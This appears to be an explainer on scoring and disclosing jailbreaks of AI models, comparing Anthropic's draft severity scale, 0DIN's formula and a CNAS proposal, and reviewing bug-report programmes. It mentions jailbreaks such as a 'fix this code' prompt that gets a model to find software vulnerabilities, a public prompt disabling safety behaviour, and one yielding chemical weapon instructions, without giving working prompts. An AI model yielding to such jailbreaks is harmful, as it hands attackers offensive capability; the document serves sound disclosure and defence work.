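Anthropic adds the scores to get a provisional level, unless the jailbreak scores zero for capability gain. In that case, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, even if it is public, easy to use and works on everything.

On Anthropic's evidence, "fix this code" would be CJS-0 because weaker models could do everything in the report. But if a tester showed that the technique also revealed vulnerabilities only Fable could find, the other three axes would affect the rating. It would get the full score for discoverability because it is now public. It would score above zero for breadth, which counts targets as well as tasks, because it worked on more than one vulnerability. It might also score fairly high for ease of weaponisation, although the researchers needed manual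 steps to produce their scripts. The rating depends heavily on whether testers try the technique on sufficiently difficult code.

Assessors can raise the provisional level but never lower it. They can raise it because of a single very dangerous output, such as a critical and hard-to-find vulnerability in widely used software, so even a narrow or unreliable jailbreak can receive a high rating. They can also raise it if the developer has no quick way to fix the problem, or if an attacker could combine the jailbreak with other known weaknesses to do more damage.

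Anthropic illustrates capability gain with hypothetical examples involving Log4Shell, a real vulnerability in widely used logging software. In two of them, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could. In the third, the model finds it today, when every security scanner detects it. The model does the same thing each time, but the third example is rated only CJS-0 because the attacker gains nothing. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes an example from the other end of the scale, a public prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour for many offensive tasks. Anthropic rates this CJS-4.

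If one company releases a powerful model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of every other company's models become less severe on this scale, because it measures gain against existing tools. That is reasonable for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, since fixing one would no longer stop an attacker. But it would be misleading as a measure of overall danger, which the release would have increased.

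### How other scores treat breadth

0DIN, which pays researchers for jailbreaks, uses a score that gives breadth a fixed weight. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* calculates a number from 0 to 10:

score = 10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.3R + 0.3F)

V is the share of tested vendors whose models the technique works on, and M is the share of tested models it works on. R, or retargetability, is the share of subjects on which it works, and F is the average quality of the output. All four run from 0 to 1, so universality across subjects contributes at most 3 points out of 10, while transfer across vendors and models contributes up to 4.

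A narrow jailbreak can score higher than a universal one. A technique that works on every model and gives perfect answers, but cannot be adapted to other subjects, would have an R of 0 and score 7. One that gives perfect answers on every subject, but works on only one of ten models, from one of five vendors, would score 6.65.

The two systems also treat other models in nearly opposite ways. A technique's 0DIN score goes up if it works on many companies' models, because 0DIN measures how much of the industry has a problem. Anthropic measures what an attacker gains from jailbreaking one particular model, so a technique's capability gain goes down if other companies' models can already provide the same help. A technique like "fix this code", which many models will respond to, could look widespread on 0DIN's scale and trivial on Anthropic's.

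CNAS proposed a third system on 26 June, four days before the controls ended. Its axes are universality, depth, "unlocks" (how dangerous the content is) and diffusion (how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak). Depth measures whether a jailbreak works for a single reply, a conversation or a long task the model carries out as an agent. Anthropic's scale does not score depth separately. CNAS also wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to assess jailbreaks, so that the government would not have to choose between a developer's account and a competitor's.

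### Criticism of the draft scale

Resilient Cyber welcomes a common scale but warns that the software industry has already made mistakes with a similar one. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates software flaws from 0 to 10, and for years US agencies used these ratings to decide how quickly to fix each flaw. The ratings did not show whether anyone was exploiting a flaw or whether an attacker could reach the affected system. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced this approach with one that considers more context.

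Anthropic's draft has a similar gap because it rates the technique without accounting for where the model is deployed. The same jailbreak is much more dangerous in an agent that can change a company's live systems than in a customer service chatbot. Resilient Cyber's author expects that most organisations will not adjust the ratings for their own deployments, just as most did not with CVSS.

The article also questions whether AI companies should control a scale that rates their own products. It suggests giving control to an independent body such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security standards and is developing its own scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The author is a founding member of that project and so has a stake in the answer, but the AI companies do have a conflict of interest.

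In late November 2026, Anthropic's post still called the scale an early draft, and there was no clear public sign that the government or other developers had adopted it.

### Where researchers can report a jailbreak

Amazon could take its finding straight to Anthropic and the Treasury Secretary. Most researchers have far fewer options, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but only from researchers they have accepted into their programmes. These researchers must sign agreements not to discuss their findings without permission, even after the company has fixed the problem. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. When Barton-Cooper emailed xAI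 in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon, the only response was automated.

The secrecy agreements are a particular problem when a jailbreak works on several companies' models, because a researcher who reports it to one company may not be free to warn the others.

Anthropic's new programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is more open than its weapons programme. Anyone can submit a finding without signing an agreement, share it with other affected companies, and publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. The programme does not pay for submissions. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic made it more open because of pressure after the shutdown, since the risks do not seem to explain the difference.

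Google has argued that reporting programmes are the wrong way to deal with jailbreaks, because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several fields. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. The *Rapid Response* experiments support this claim for familiar strategies and modest variations on them. The prompt "Fix this code" is a harder case, because most similar prompts are legitimate.

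Barton-Cooper and Gleave support Anthropic's severity scale but object to developers grading reports about their own models, since a company that boasts of its safeguards has a reason to play down a successful attack. They propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade each jailbreak, notify every affected company and the government at the same time, and let the researcher publish after a fixed period. Software security has had a similar body, CERT/CC, since 1988. FLARE-AI, a tool that researchers from six US universities released in July 2026, already sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC, but AI companies do not have to respond.
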